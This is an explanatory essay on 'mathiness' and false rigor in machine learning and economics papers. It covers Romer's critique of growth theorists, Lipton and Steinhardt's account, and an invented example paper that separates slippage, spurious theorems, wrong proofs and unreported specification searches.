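# Mathiness and false rigor in machine learning and economics scholarship

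## What mathiness means and what counts as evidence of it

Mathiness is a term of criticism for academic writing in which mathematics gives a paper more authority than its argument or evidence justifies. The economist Paul Romer brought the word into scholarly debate in 2015, when he accused several prominent growth theorists of it. In 2018, two machine learning researchers, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt, applied it to their own field. All three use mathematics in their own work, and they objected to papers in which the equations and the prose do not fit together.

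In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, Romer (2015) contrasted mathiness with good mathematical theory, which ties words so tightly to symbols that a reader always knows what a word stands for. Mathiness also mixes words and symbols, but it "leaves ample room for slippage" between what the equations establish and what the author writes in prose, or between theoretical statements and statements about the observable world. Romer also saw a motive for mathiness, which was that it let a faction in a scholarly dispute defend its position while appearing to do science.

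Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed mathiness as one of four bad habits, defining it as the mixing of formal and informal claims without a clear account of how the two relate. They argued that vague definitions hide problems in the theory and that a show of technical depth props up weak arguments in the prose. They left out the motive Romer had alleged, included their own papers among the examples, and wrote that the pattern does not indict a paper's authors. About half a year earlier, Romer had softened his own wording on motive. In an online exchange that he reprinted in *Clear and Precise Scientific Communication* (Romer, 2017), he first blamed intent, then, after an objection, suggested that "problem of attention" might be the better phrase.

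The definitions still differ on whether mathematics that serves no purpose counts as mathiness. When the economist Dietz Vollrath complained of "decorative math", Romer replied in *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell* that this was a different problem, one he had not thought about enough, and granted that he could define mathiness more precisely. Lipton and Steinhardt treat theorems that authors insert only to impress as a central case of mathiness.

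### Formal claims and the two links

A formal claim is a statement precise enough to prove or refute from stated assumptions. "The sum of two odd numbers is even" is a formal claim, but "this network understands language" is not one until somebody defines "understands". A model is a simplified version of some part of the world, written as a set of assumptions, such as an economy with one good and identical workers. A proof is the chain of steps from the assumptions to the conclusion, and a theorem is a formal claim that somebody has proved, so every theorem is conditional on its assumptions.

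Vagueness protects a claim from refutation. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that InstaHide, a privacy method for machine learning, came with no definition of what would count as breaking it, so nobody could write a paper that broke it. *Position* (2025), a proposal that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations, quotes the complaint.

A formal paper needs two links to support a claim about the world, one of which connects its words to its symbols. Romer's *Illustrating Mathiness* uses a computer program to show what happens when that link breaks. Source code contains instructions for the machine and comments for human readers. Suppose the comments describe a method for finding prime numbers, and the program runs without error and prints "17 is the largest prime". A friend who knows the programming language then explains that the code only sorts a list,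 and that 17 is the largest prime on it. The code works, but anyone who trusted the comments now wrongly believes that there are no primes larger than 17.

The other link runs from theory to observation. A symbol has to correspond to something a person could count or measure. Romer's example of good practice is Robert Solow's 1956 theory of growth, in which the variable "capital" matches both a figure in the national accounts and machines that anybody can see. The economist John Kay, in *Beware "mathiness"* (2015), thought this step was all too easy to skip, because an author can write down a symbol without asking what observable fact it stands for.

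A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, and rejects the proof if any step lacks justification. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, explains that this guarantees the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. Human readers still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what the author meant in words, and whether it was worth proving. Coretto gives an example from September 2026, when OpenAI released an AI-made proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, together with a Lean version. Bastounis and colleagues objected that the theorem verified in Lean establishes less than the accompanying paper claims.

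Careful people also find it hard to match words to symbols. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), based mostly at Imperial College London, spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from the *Annals*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics, into Lean by hand. After reviewing the translations themselves, they ran several AI audits, which found nothing of mathematical significance in 32 cases. In 7, the published theorem lacked an assumption without which it is false, and in the remaining 11 the team's translation contained a mistake. Nearly all the missing assumptions were trivial. One theorem, for example, fails only when a certain quantity equals 1, because the bound then contains the logarithm of 1, which is zero. Specialists supply such conditions without thinking, so a small gap between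 words and symbols is weak evidence of anything worse.

### Five faults in one invented paper

Critics of false rigor often conflate five faults that take different evidence to expose. An invented paper helps to distinguish them. Suppose a team proposes "tethered training" for image classifiers, which are networks that label photographs. Slight changes to a photograph's pixels can often make such a network give the wrong label. Tethered training adds a penalty that keeps the weights (the adjustable numbers) in the network's last layer small. The team reports that its network labels 61% of altered photographs correctly, against 54% for an ordinary one. They also prove a theorem and call the method "provably robust" in the abstract.

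Their theorem is about linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. If a model has two weights, 3 and 4, the length of that pair is 5, by Pythagoras. Moving the inputs a distance of at most 0.1 can then change the output by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and the change reaches 0.5 when the inputs move the full 0.1 in the direction of the weights. *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the general rule that the change can range from minus to plus δ times the length of the weights, where δ is the largest nudge allowed. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, use the matching formula for the worst-case error. For each data point, they add δ times the length of the weights to the size of the ordinary error, then square the sum. In the example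 above, an ordinary error of 0.2 becomes a worst-case error of 0.7 before squaring. The theorem is true, and small weights do limit the harm that a nudge can do to a linear model.

The slippage is in the phrase "provably robust". The theorem limits the effect of small changes to the inputs of the network's last layer, but anyone who reads the abstract will think of small changes to the photograph. The last layer is a linear model whose inputs are computed by the earlier layers, and a tiny change to the photograph can grow on its way through those layers. The exact worst case is much harder to find for a whole network. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes the exact calculation as intractable at every training step, and openly uses a formula for a linearised version of its network as an approximation.

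If the tethered-training team deleted "provably robust" and wrote plainly that the theorem concerns linear models, the slippage would be gone. The theorem would still be spurious, because even if true it does not support the paper's main claim that a deep network copes with altered photographs. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors check themselves by asking whether they would rely on the explanation to make a prediction or to get a system working.

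A wrong proof is a different fault from a spurious theorem. Suppose a proof allows every input to change by up to 0.1 but still uses the length of the weight vector in its bound. With weights of 3 and 4, the length is 5, so the claimed limit on the output's change is 0.5. The output can actually change by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Replacing the length with the sum of the weights' absolute values corrects the bound in one line, but the theorem remains just as irrelevant to photographs. A proof checker such as Lean would have caught the error in the proof but not the theorem's irrelevance.

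The authors then explain that the penalty works because it "smooths the network's decision surface", but they neither define smoothness nor measure it. This is speculation written as explanation, an untested guess presented as an established cause. The guess may be right. Lipton and Steinhardt object that claims made in terms this vague can't be true or false, and that later authors repeat such guesses as fact.

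Suppose the team got the 61% by training its network with forty strengths of the penalty and reporting the best result, but ran the ordinary network only once. Some of the seven-point gap, perhaps all of it, would then come from the extra attempts. This is an unreported specification search, in which authors try many versions of an analysis and disclose only some. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a similar problem in machine learning, where authors credit a new design with gains that came from better tuning. Readers cannot detect an undisclosed search from the paper alone, because every equation can be correct and every word can match its symbol.

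Strictly, only the slippage and the spurious theorem are mathiness, and the spurious theorem fits Romer's own definition loosely. The other three faults come up in the same debates because they also make a paper look more rigorous than it is.

Romer does not count heavy use of mathematics or honest mistakes as mathiness. His *Mathiness and Academic Identity* lists six true-or-false statements about his position, all of them false. They include the claims that economists should use less mathematics, that abstract models which may never help with data are examples of mathiness, and that errors in mathematical arguments are too. He wants more mathematics, because it forces authors to define their words and use them consistently. In the 2015 article, he had already noted a flaw in a proof by the economist Robert Lucas and said it was no sign of mathiness, since anyone who does mathematics knows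 how easily such oversights happen.

There is also nothing wrong with proving things about a model far simpler than the real system. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) defends the practice and counts exactly solvable settings, such as deep linear networks, as early pieces of a real theory. *Position* (2026), which calls for putting ideas at the centre of machine learning research, is more cautious because theorists often rely on stylised models that differ from leading systems. It recommends treating theory as partial and idealised, but not giving it up. Under either view, a theorem about linear models could be useful, as long as it is not used to claim that real systems are "provably robust".

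### What each kind of evidence can show

Close reading can establish that a particular paper has a fault. Anyone can compare the abstract of the tethered-training paper with its theorem, see the mismatch, and check another reader's judgment of it. Close reading does not show how common the fault is, because critics choose their cases. Lipton and Steinhardt deliberately chose theirs from established researchers, to spare students, and said they were not giving a balanced view of the field. Within days of Romer's article, Digitopoly's *Mathiness* (2015), a largely sympathetic post on an economics blog, noted that his examples do not necessarily mean the problem is pervasive and called the idea that it is growing "something worth testing".

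Arguments about method concern what a type of model or inference could show even when used honestly. Their strength depends on their premises, and counting bad papers can't settle them. A re-analysis gives more concrete evidence by repeating a published calculation on the same data under other defensible choices. For tethered training, that would mean reporting all forty results. If the advantage disappears at most of the penalty strengths, the headline figure depended on which strength was chosen. If it survives at nearly all of them, the search did little harm.

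To learn whether an explanation is true, researchers have to change the supposed cause and observe the effect. If smoothness protects the network, other ways of making it smoother should protect it too. An ablation, which removes one part of a system to measure its contribution, would show whether the penalty matters at all. A failed test counts against the explanation but is not by itself evidence of mathiness, since people can state a false hypothesis clearly.

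Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of technical depth. Testing that anecdotal claim takes an experiment in which researchers give two random groups of readers the same summary, add an irrelevant equation to one version, and compare the ratings. Any difference measures how much that equation influenced those readers. It does not show that the equations in any published paper serve no purpose.

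Counts across many papers show how common something is if it is easy to recognise. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran an error checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 model on 2,500 papers from three leading machine learning venues. It flagged 4.66 mistakes per paper on average, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 flags they examined. The researchers limited the checker to objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, and excluded judgements of importance. It might well catch the tethered-training team's faulty bound. But a true theorem that supports nothing contains no such mistake, so error counts don't reliably show how common mathiness is.

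Researchers who test AI systems as authors or referees have an advantage over those who study published papers, because they can plant a fault and so know the right answer. Bianchi and colleagues put 90 mistakes into copies of five papers, and their own checker found 60% of them. That figure holds for one model and for faults that anyone can mark right or wrong. But to plant a spurious theorem, a researcher must first decide what the paper's main claim is, and competent referees can disagree about that.

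## Romer's reading of growth theory papers, and the replies

Romer made his case in a five-page article in 2015, through close readings of economists who had written on economic growth, the field that studies why output per person rises over decades. He criticised Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott, Robert Lucas (his own thesis adviser), Lucas again with Benjamin Moll, and Thomas Piketty with Gabriel Zucman. He also attacked Michele Boldrin and David Levine, whose model of "perfectly competitive" innovation starts with a monopolist. He thought all of them except Piketty and Zucman were using mathiness to protect price-taking, the assumption that each buyer and seller treats the market price as given.

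On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith praised the article as a master class in catching errors. He also thought it a rather loose collection of complaints, because vague arguments, dubious definitions, bad assumptions and mathematical errors are very different things. They also take different evidence to prove, since a calculation can show whether a limit exists but not what an author meant.

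### "Location" as an input

McGrattan and Prescott's 2010 article on the US current account (the balance of a country's trade and income with the rest of the world) adds a new input to production, labelled "location", alongside inputs such as hours of work and machines. Romer objected that the quantity of location has no unit of measurement and that the word refers to nothing a person could observe. Economists who study product differentiation and geography had already given "location" precise meanings, but with completely different equations. McGrattan and Prescott also assert that a country's supply of location is proportional to its number of residents. Romer asked what mechanism would then raise output if a country gained children and pensioners while its workforce stayed the same.

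Romer contrasted location with "human capital", a term for workers' acquired skills that Gary Becker's theory of wages made precise. Smith saw at most a minor difference between the two concepts. He objected that nobody can buy human capital on its own, so a country's stock of it can't be valued as cleanly as its delivery trucks. Romer replied in *Ed Prescott is No Robert Solow, No Gary Becker* that Becker's theory had immediate implications for measurement and connected evidence on individuals to theories of the whole economy. He offered to bet $10,000 that McGrattan and Prescott's idea of location would not lead to a revision of the official US statistics. The bet is a fair test of whether the concept is useful, but even a perfectly clear concept could fail it.

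The same post quotes the 2010 article and a companion paper from 2009, and some of the passages are less damaging to McGrattan and Prescott than Romer suggests. In his own article, he had complained that they did not explain why they tied location to population. They had given a thin explanation in 2009, that locations correspond to markets and that some number of people makes up a market. Romer later objected that this statement is meaningless in a model of perfect competition.

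He was harsher still about "technology capital", the authors' term for things like a brand, which a firm can use in many places at once. They describe one unit of it as a set of technologies, one for each location. Romer called this gibberish because the model counts technology capital in amounts such as 2 or 10, and he could not see what two of these sets would be. The 2010 article numbers the brands, with Wal-Mart as 1 and Home Depot as 2. Romer argued that the mathematics makes Wal-Mart use one unit for every location, which comes to more than 300 million units because in the model the United States has as many locations as people.

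That inference fits badly with the definition he quotes a few lines earlier. If a firm can use the same technology capital in many locations at once, one unit of the Wal-Mart brand is enough for the whole country, and two units are two brands. Perhaps the equations contradict this reading, but the prose allows it. Romer did read the work carefully, though. He had been the discussant for the 2009 paper, had worked through the mathematics and had talked with its authors. They thanked him in a 2007 version, an acknowledgment that later embarrassed him.

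The economist David Andolfatto thought Romer's complaint about McGrattan and Prescott amounted to a request for better writing. The complaint is more serious than that, because rewriting would not supply the missing unit of measurement, and anyone can check that it is missing. Whether a model needs such a unit is a matter of standards. The charge that the text makes no sense depends on Romer's reading, and at least one of his examples has a sensible alternative reading.

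### Lucas on books and blueprints

In "Ideas and Growth" (2009), Lucas wrote that some knowledge can be embodied in books, blueprints and machines, that economists know how to put such capital into a growth model, and that "doing so does not by itself provide an engine of sustained growth". Romer replied that this is false. Models in which firms keep inventing new kinds of capital goods, or better versions of old ones, are counterexamples, because growth continues for as long as they do.

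The economist Brad DeLong explained in Equitable Growth's *Over at Project Syndicate* that the sentence holds if the return on this kind of capital eventually drops to zero as people accumulate more of it. The thousandth copy of a machine, for example, would add next to nothing. DeLong accused Lucas of presenting what is true of one class of models as true of the world.

Andolfatto thought the charge was an opinion about the use of English and had nothing to do with mathematics. He asked whether everyone would have been happier if Lucas had written that embodied knowledge does not "necessarily" sustain growth. A commenter on his post answered that neither wording was enough, and that Lucas should have limited the claim to the one model in his paper. One counterexample refutes the claim that books never sustain growth, while the claim that they don't always do so is plainly true. Lucas's "by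 itself" could mean either, and nobody in the exchange disputed a result about any model. Andolfatto is right that the quarrel is about English, but it is also about mathiness, which Romer defines as a gap between the words and the symbols.

In *Why the Mathiness in Lucas (2009) Matters*, Romer then made a stronger argument about Lucas's own model. In that model each piece of knowledge has a number, and a person who holds the knowledge numbered x produces x units of output a year. Somebody already holds every piece, however large its number. Romer gives the name Mr. Googolplex to the person whose productivity is a googolplex times the average (a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Anyone who meets Mr. Googolplex becomes, on average, a googolplex times more productive, but he can meet only a few people a year. If he wrote down what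 he would have told them and sent everybody a copy, total output would rise by a factor of a googolplex. Both he and his readers have every incentive to make this happen, and economists normally assume that people act on their incentives.

Romer concluded that Lucas could keep growth in the model at a sensible rate only by strictly limiting how knowledge passes between people, and that the sentence about books served to hide this. The first claim follows from the model if a book can teach as much as a conversation. One of Andolfatto's commenters questioned that premise by imagining a virus that kills everybody over the age of eight but leaves the libraries intact. The commenter doubted that the survivors would advance technology as fast as their parents had. Romer's second claim is about Lucas's intent, which readers can't establish from the text.

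Lucas and Moll (2014) stated the restriction openly in *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time*, writing that anyone who wants to know more has to work at it and be lucky in whom they meet. They also tried a version in which a learner is less likely to absorb an idea the further ahead its owner is, but the probability never falls below a fixed floor, and the growth rate is proportional to that floor. Growth in this version still depends on people learning from others who are arbitrarily far ahead of them, so Mr. Googolplex would remain a problem.

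Romer objected to "a style that lets economists draw invalid inferences" from a model, not to the assumption that somebody already holds every idea. In a later clarification, he called that assumption reasonable to investigate and recalled that he had abandoned his own first growth model once it had served its purpose. Andolfatto read the clarification as a softening of the original charge and remarked drily that every other style permits invalid inferences too.

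### Two limits in Lucas and Moll

The 2014 model extends the one from 2009. Each person divides the day between producing goods and searching for ideas. A searcher meets someone at random, observes how productive that person is, and copies the technique if it is better, so everyone's productivity is the highest they have ever come across. Copying stops when nobody better is left to meet. To keep it going, Lucas and Moll assume that at the start somebody is above every level of productivity, however high. In their benchmark case, doubling the level cuts the share of people above it to about a quarter at high levels.

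Taken literally, as they say, this means that all knowledge already exists at time 0. For readers who struggle with that, they offer another interpretation, which they argue is "observationally equivalent". In it, knowledge at time 0 has an upper bound, and new knowledge arrives "at arbitrarily low frequency". In the fuller analysis later in the article, people draw on a separate source of undiscovered ideas at a rate β, and growth settles at a rate that is the same for any β above zero.

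A toy function, not Lucas and Moll's own equation, illustrates the issue. Suppose the growth rate after t years is 2% × (1 − e^(−βt)). Growth starts at zero and, for any positive β, rises towards 2% over time.

| β | Growth at year 300 | Years until growth reaches 1% | Growth in the very long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.90% | 69 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 0.52% | 693 | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.06% | 6,931 | 2% |

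Growth approaches 2% along a row, where β is fixed and time goes to infinity. It approaches zero down the column for year 300, as β shrinks. The answer depends on the order of the limits, so growth approaches no single value as β goes to zero and time goes to infinity together.

In the article's *Appendix*, Romer states the corresponding result for Lucas and Moll's model. For any date T and any positive growth rate ε, there is a threshold such that, for every positive β below it, growth stays under ε at every date up to T. In the toy function, for example, growth stays below 0.01% for ten thousand years if β is less than about five in ten million. He also plots growth for economies with successively lower β. At year 300, the rate falls from nearly 2% to nearly zero as β decreases, whereas the economy that starts with unlimited knowledge is growing at close to 2%. An observer could therefore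 tell the two kinds of economy apart by measuring growth at finite dates. They share only the limit at infinite time, which nobody can observe.

In their defence, Lucas and Moll do explain, eighteen pages after making the claim, that by "observational equivalence" they mean identical behaviour in the limit as time goes to infinity. The claim is true in that sense, and their limits are correct. But economists normally use the phrase for theories that no data could tell apart, and the passage that first describes the alternative in detail contains no warning that the phrase is used differently. Romer says that he and others pointed out the problem before publication, and that Lucas and Moll kept the analysis anyway. He took the journal's decision to print it as a possible sign that readers had come to expect mathiness.

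A post on the blog Information Transfer Economics argued that the mistake was Romer's. It said that 1/β is the typical waiting time for new knowledge, so it makes sense to look at the economy long after that time has passed. Taking β to zero first describes an economy in which new knowledge never arrives, unlike any real economy. Kim (2016), in *Paul Romer's mathiness paper*, thought that Romer was right but that Lucas and Moll "aren't really wrong". In Kim's view, their order of limits makes sense unless β is close to zero, because growth then almost never reaches the long-run rate, and a conclusion about that rate is mathematically correct but economically meaningless.

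The blogger's argument holds for any given β, but it doesn't justify the phrase "arbitrarily low", because for any measurement date, some β is too small for the new knowledge to have made a difference by then. Lucas and Moll could have avoided the problem by giving a range for β and reporting how long growth takes to start.

The delay is also much shorter than the toy function suggests. In the toy function, cutting β to a tenth makes the delay ten times longer. In Lucas and Moll's model people copy one another, so a new idea spreads exponentially once a few people have it. Their article gives an exact solution for the case where everybody meets others at a constant rate. When β is small, it enters that solution almost only as β times an exponential in time, so each tenfold cut in β adds the same number of years to the delay. With their benchmark figures, and the same figure for the spread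 of undiscovered ideas, the meeting rate is 0.04 a year and a tenfold cut adds about 58 years. A millionfold cut adds about 345 years. Growth can therefore take off long before 1/β years have passed, and the blogger understated Lucas and Moll's case. Romer's proposition still holds, since the delay has no upper limit, but β must be extremely small to hold growth near zero for several centuries.

Romer made another complaint about this part of the article in a Twitter exchange with the economist Luis Garicano, which he reprinted in *Feynman Integrity*. The alternative model has an upper bound on knowledge only at time 0. For growth to last, the outside source must contain ideas above every level, and a few people begin to draw on it immediately. The model therefore still relies on an inexhaustible stock of ideas, but places it outside people's heads. Romer did not mind this assumption, but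 he thought it wrong to call such a model bounded. Garicano, who was defending Lucas as one of the most transparent modellers in the profession, agreed that the authors should have been open about this.

Mathematics can settle more of this case than of Romer's other three. Anyone can verify that taking the limits in the two orders gives different answers, and that the economies differ at every finite date once β is small enough. The remaining question is how lenient to be about a definition that comes eighteen pages late.

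### Piketty, Zucman and the saving rate

Piketty and Zucman (2014) study the ratio of wealth to national income in rich countries since 1700. They use the formula W/Y = s/g, in which W is wealth, Y is income, s is the share of income that people save and g is the growth rate. The formula holds when the ratio is steady, because wealth then grows as fast as income and each year's saving must equal g times wealth. With saving of 10% and growth of 3%, wealth settles at 3.33 times income. If growth halves to 1.5% and saving stays at 10%, the ratio doubles to 6.67.

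This formula uses net saving and net income, which exclude depreciation, the yearly wear on buildings and machines. Gross figures include it. Romer acknowledged that Piketty and Zucman stated this themselves and gave the gross version of the formula, s/(g + δ), where δ is the depreciation rate. He had learned from the economists Per Krusell and Anthony Smith how much the choice between net and gross matters. In his example, depreciation is 3% of wealth, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow for a country with a net income of 100.

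| | Growth 3% | Growth 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Net saving | 10 | 10 |
| Wealth | 333 | 667 |
| Depreciation | 10 | 20 |
| Gross income | 110 | 120 |
| Gross saving | 20 | 30 |
| Gross saving rate | 18.2% | 25% |

To keep the net rate at 10%, people in the slower economy must save a quarter of their gross income, up from 18.2%, because they have twice as much capital to maintain. Romer splits the doubling into three factors. The fall in growth would raise the ratio of wealth to gross income by a factor of 1.333 if the gross saving rate stayed at 18.2%. The rise in the gross saving rate contributes 1.375. The rise in gross income relative to net income contributes the remaining 1.091, and the three factors multiply to 2. Most people who read "growth halves and wealth doubles" probably wouldn't guess that it assumes a considerable increase in gross saving.

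Krusell and Smith (2014), in *Is Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism Fundamental*, argue that this theory of saving is hard to justify. If the net saving rate is constant, the gross rate approaches 100% as growth approaches zero. In the example above, it would already be 44% at 0.5% growth. In the textbook growth model and the theory of optimal saving, the net saving rate falls to zero when growth does.

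In Equitable Growth's *The Theory of Growth and Inequality*, DeLong wrote that Romer had accused the wrong economists of mathiness and that Krusell and Smith were the guilty ones. They had set depreciation at 10% a year, although Piketty's estimate for the whole economy was between 1% and 2%. At 10%, a country whose wealth is four times its output loses 40% of that output to wear and tear. For France before the First World War, with a ratio of seven, the loss would be 70%, which DeLong called absurd. A revised version of Krusell and Smith's paper used a lower rate, but it was still more than twice Piketty's historical estimates.

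The depreciation rate matters a good deal. If people keep their gross saving rate fixed while growth falls from 3% to 1.5%, the ratio of wealth to gross income rises by 13% when depreciation is 10%, by 33% when it is 3%, and by 43% when it is 2%. Romer's own example uses 3%, which is also above the range DeLong gives for Piketty. But DeLong's objection doesn't affect the point about gross saving approaching 100%, which holds for any positive rate of depreciation.

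This is the weakest of the four examples of mathiness. The article contains no mathematical error, its words match its symbols, and the authors disclosed the condition on which the formula depends. Romer praised their empirical work for "admirable clarity and precision" and complained only that they had presented the theory in less detail. Only data on saving can show whether people hold their net or their gross saving rate steady when growth slows.

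### Who answered, and what Romer made of it

Neither Lucas nor Moll appears to have published a reply. Their defenders were mostly bloggers and fellow economists. In *Needs More Math Needs More Cowbell*, Romer wrote that he had predicted before publishing that people on the other side would openly defend the papers if he was wrong and anonymously attack his motives if he was right. He reported anonymous attacks and said they had made him more confident that he was right.

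The inference is weak because unpleasant comments from strangers have no bearing on what happens to growth as β shrinks, and authors may ignore a public attack for many reasons. Some critics also did what Romer said they would do if he was wrong. Andolfatto argued from Lucas's text that the sentence about books was harmless, and Information Transfer Economics worked through the limits.

Romer also described private conversations with economists sympathetic to the "freshwater" school, a nickname for macroeconomists in the tradition of Lucas and Prescott. He said they tended to agree that an author had done what he alleged but disagreed that it was wrong, saying that everybody does it and that his criticism helped the other camp. In *Feynman Integrity* he admitted that such reports are weak evidence at best, since he could not name the people and might have misheard them. The title refers to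 the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that scientists should volunteer every detail that could cast doubt on their own results. Romer wanted economists to endorse that standard in public, and knew of nobody in the freshwater group who would.

Garicano defended Lucas on his record, saying that Lucas had written transparently enough over a lifetime to earn Garicano's trust and was less guilty of mathiness than 99% of his peers. Romer answered that no record of achievement can exempt a scientist from having each paper checked. He is right, though a good record is a reason to look for a charitable reading before concluding that there isn't one. Romer's own claims should be checked too, including the one about Wal-Mart's 300 million units.

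## The dispute over price-taking, and why Romer thought mathiness would spread

Romer accused growth theorists of using mathiness to protect the assumption of price-taking. A wheat farmer is a price-taker because buyers go elsewhere if she asks for more than the going rate. Romer argued that firms in a market like that have nothing left over to reward an inventor, so a theory that assumes price-taking can't explain why anyone sets out to invent.

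### Why price-takers cannot pay for an idea

In *Market Power versus Price-taking in Economic Growth*, Vollrath asked readers to imagine an exact copy of the Earth, where people follow the same blueprints and produce as much as we do. The two planets together would have twice the rival inputs, which are things only one firm can use at a time, such as nails, machines and hours of work. They would also produce twice the output, with no new ideas. Economists call this property constant returns to scale in rival inputs.

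Suppose that output equals A × √K × √L, where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and A measures the quality of the ideas in use. With A = 2 and K = L = 100, output is 2 × 10 × 10 = 200. Doubling K and L gives 400, as the replica Earth requires. A price-taking firm hires workers until the output that one more would add, called the marginal product of labor, equals the wage. A 101st worker would raise output to 200.998, an addition of almost exactly 1, so the wage is 1 and the 100 workers earn 100 in total. Machines earn the other 100 by the same calculation, which leaves nothing to pay whoever came up with the ideas.

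Euler's theorem, a result from calculus, guarantees the same outcome for any formula with constant returns, however good the ideas are. Suppose firms tried to set aside 20 for the inventor and split the other 180 between workers and machines, at 0.90 each. A firm could then hire a worker who adds 1 for only 0.90, so firms would compete for workers until the wage rose back to 1.

In a post that Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) quotes, Vollrath later reduced the problem to three statements: output has constant returns in rival inputs; nonrival inputs, such as ideas, receive some of the income; and rival inputs earn their marginal products. An economist can keep any two of these but not all three. Romer gives up the third, which means giving up price-taking. He prefers monopolistic competition, in which many firms compete but each is the only seller of its own product and can charge more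 than it costs to make.

Romer used mobile phones to show what is at stake. The world had none in 1970 and more than 6 billion by the time he wrote. In the simplest version of his example, each unit of phone service costs 1 to supply once the design exists. If the price is 1, the benefit to society is 1 per person, but sellers only cover their running costs, so nobody recovers the cost of the design. A monopolist would charge 2, which reduces the benefit to 0.75 per person and earns the seller 0.25 from each. That comes to 25 in a village of 100 people and 2.5 billion in a connected market of 10 billion people.

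Moving from the village to the global market multiplies the benefit by 100 million, which makes the loss of a quarter look trivial. Romer called the differences between price-taking and price-setting "relatively minor" compared with the consequences of nonrivalry. He objected to price-taking because it leaves the discovery and spread of ideas to chance.

Romer had once accepted that drawback. His doctoral thesis used an older approach, going back to Alfred Marshall, in which knowledge spills over to every firm for free. Firms can still be price-takers under this approach because ideas earn nothing. He came to think that it left too much unexplained, including how far the spillovers reach. Knowledge might spread only within a city or country, or only between people who meet face to face.

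In Vollrath's classification, Lucas drops payment for ideas, while McGrattan and Prescott drop constant returns. To see the role of their "location" input, suppose that output is 2 × K^0.4 × L^0.4 × N^0.2, where N is location and all three inputs are 100. Output is again 200, and paying each input its marginal product gives 80 to machines, 80 to workers and 40 to location. If nobody has to pay for location, the modeller has 40 to give to the owners of ideas. In *Euler's Theorem Denialism*, Romer accused Prescott of making this transfer. The transfer also explains why Romer cared so much that location has no unit of measurement. In Vollrath's view, a model may drop any of the three statements, and the mathiness is in obscuring which one it has dropped.

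Romer noted that some economists try to escape the theorem by denying that replication is possible. One way is to suppose that doubling the inputs more than doubles output, but that makes price-taking harder to sustain. If the exponents in the first formula were 0.6 instead of 0.5, doubling the inputs would multiply output by 2.3, and paying each input its marginal product would take 120% of output, so firms could not pay in full even for labor and machines.

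### Boldrin and Levine's first copy

In *Perfectly Competitive Innovation*, Boldrin and Levine (2002) denied that nonrivalry matters to the economics of innovation. Many people can use the fundamental theorem of calculus at once, but Boldrin and Levine held that it has no economic value until somebody learns it or builds it into a product. Even software needs space on a particular computer, and copying it takes time. They conceded that the cost of copying can be tiny, but argued that "even a minuscule amount of rivalry" overturns the standard results.

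In their model an innovator spends C to create the first copy of something, such as a song. Whoever owns a copy can enjoy it or use it to make β copies by the next period. There is no patent or copyright, so the innovator sells the first copy at the competitive price, q₀. Every later copy descends from that one, so q₀ equals the discounted value of all the enjoyment that will ever come from it. The innovator goes ahead if C is no greater than q₀.

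Faster copying can help the innovator, though people usually expect it to be ruinous. Suppose demand has the same shape as in the phone example, copies are divisible and wear out when somebody enjoys them, and people value next period's enjoyment at 80% of this period's. If each copy yields 1.25 copies a period later, q₀ is 2.24 in the model. If each yields 1.5, q₀ rises to 5, and an innovation costing 4 becomes worthwhile. Under other kinds of demand, q₀ may fall as copying speeds up, but never below what people would pay to enjoy the first copy immediately. Boldrin and Levine cite films, which studios will go on making without copyright if the first cinema run covers the cost.

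According to Reason's *Creation Myths* (2003), Robert Solow, whose growth theory Romer treats as the standard of good practice, wrote to Boldrin and Levine that the paper was "an eye-opener" and suggested refinements.

Romer objected to the title *Perfectly competitive innovation*. Economists associate "perfectly competitive" with well-known results about markets in which no seller can influence the price, but the innovator in this model is the only seller in the first period. She takes the price as given because Boldrin and Levine assume she does. In the abstract of the published version, Boldrin and Levine (2008) claimed that competition sustains innovation "in the complete absence of monopoly power". Yet in a passage Romer quotes from the same article, they say that the innovator has a monopoly in the initial period "by necessity", and ask why they ignore her incentive to restrict supply.

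That is slippage, as any reader can verify by comparing the two passages. It undermines the title more than the economics. A monopolist could always choose to sell the competitive quantity, so she would normally earn at least as much by using her market power as by ignoring it. If the innovation is profitable under Boldrin and Levine's assumption, it should also be profitable without it. Their model does show that an innovator can profit from a head start, but a head start is a temporary monopoly, which Romer's framework already allows for. In an interview in Equitable Growth's *Rent-Seeking, Price-Taking Competition, Paul Romer, and the History of Economic Thought*, he lists secrecy alongside patents and copyright as a source of control over ideas, and says that too much protection can be harmful.

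In *The Assumptions in Growth Theory*, Romer agreed with Vollrath that Boldrin and Levine are best read as treating ideas as public goods that earn nothing. He thought their discussion of open source software was the most interesting part, although they offered no model of why people contribute to it. He also predicted that defenders of price-taking would next deny that nonrival goods exist, arguing that a blog post is useless without a reader's knowledge. He replied that land is also useless without labour, yet nobody concludes that land does not exist. His reply answers the crude version of the argument, but not Boldrin and Levine's claim that copying takes time.

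### What price-taking means

Andolfatto replied that Romer was wrong on a technical point. He and Glenn MacDonald had written a growth model in which firms take prices as given and can still keep nonrival ideas partly to themselves, because imitators must spend something to acquire them. In an extension, a discovery spreads quickly through a small group of firms, but one large enough that no member can affect the price. Those firms profit while the others try to catch up.

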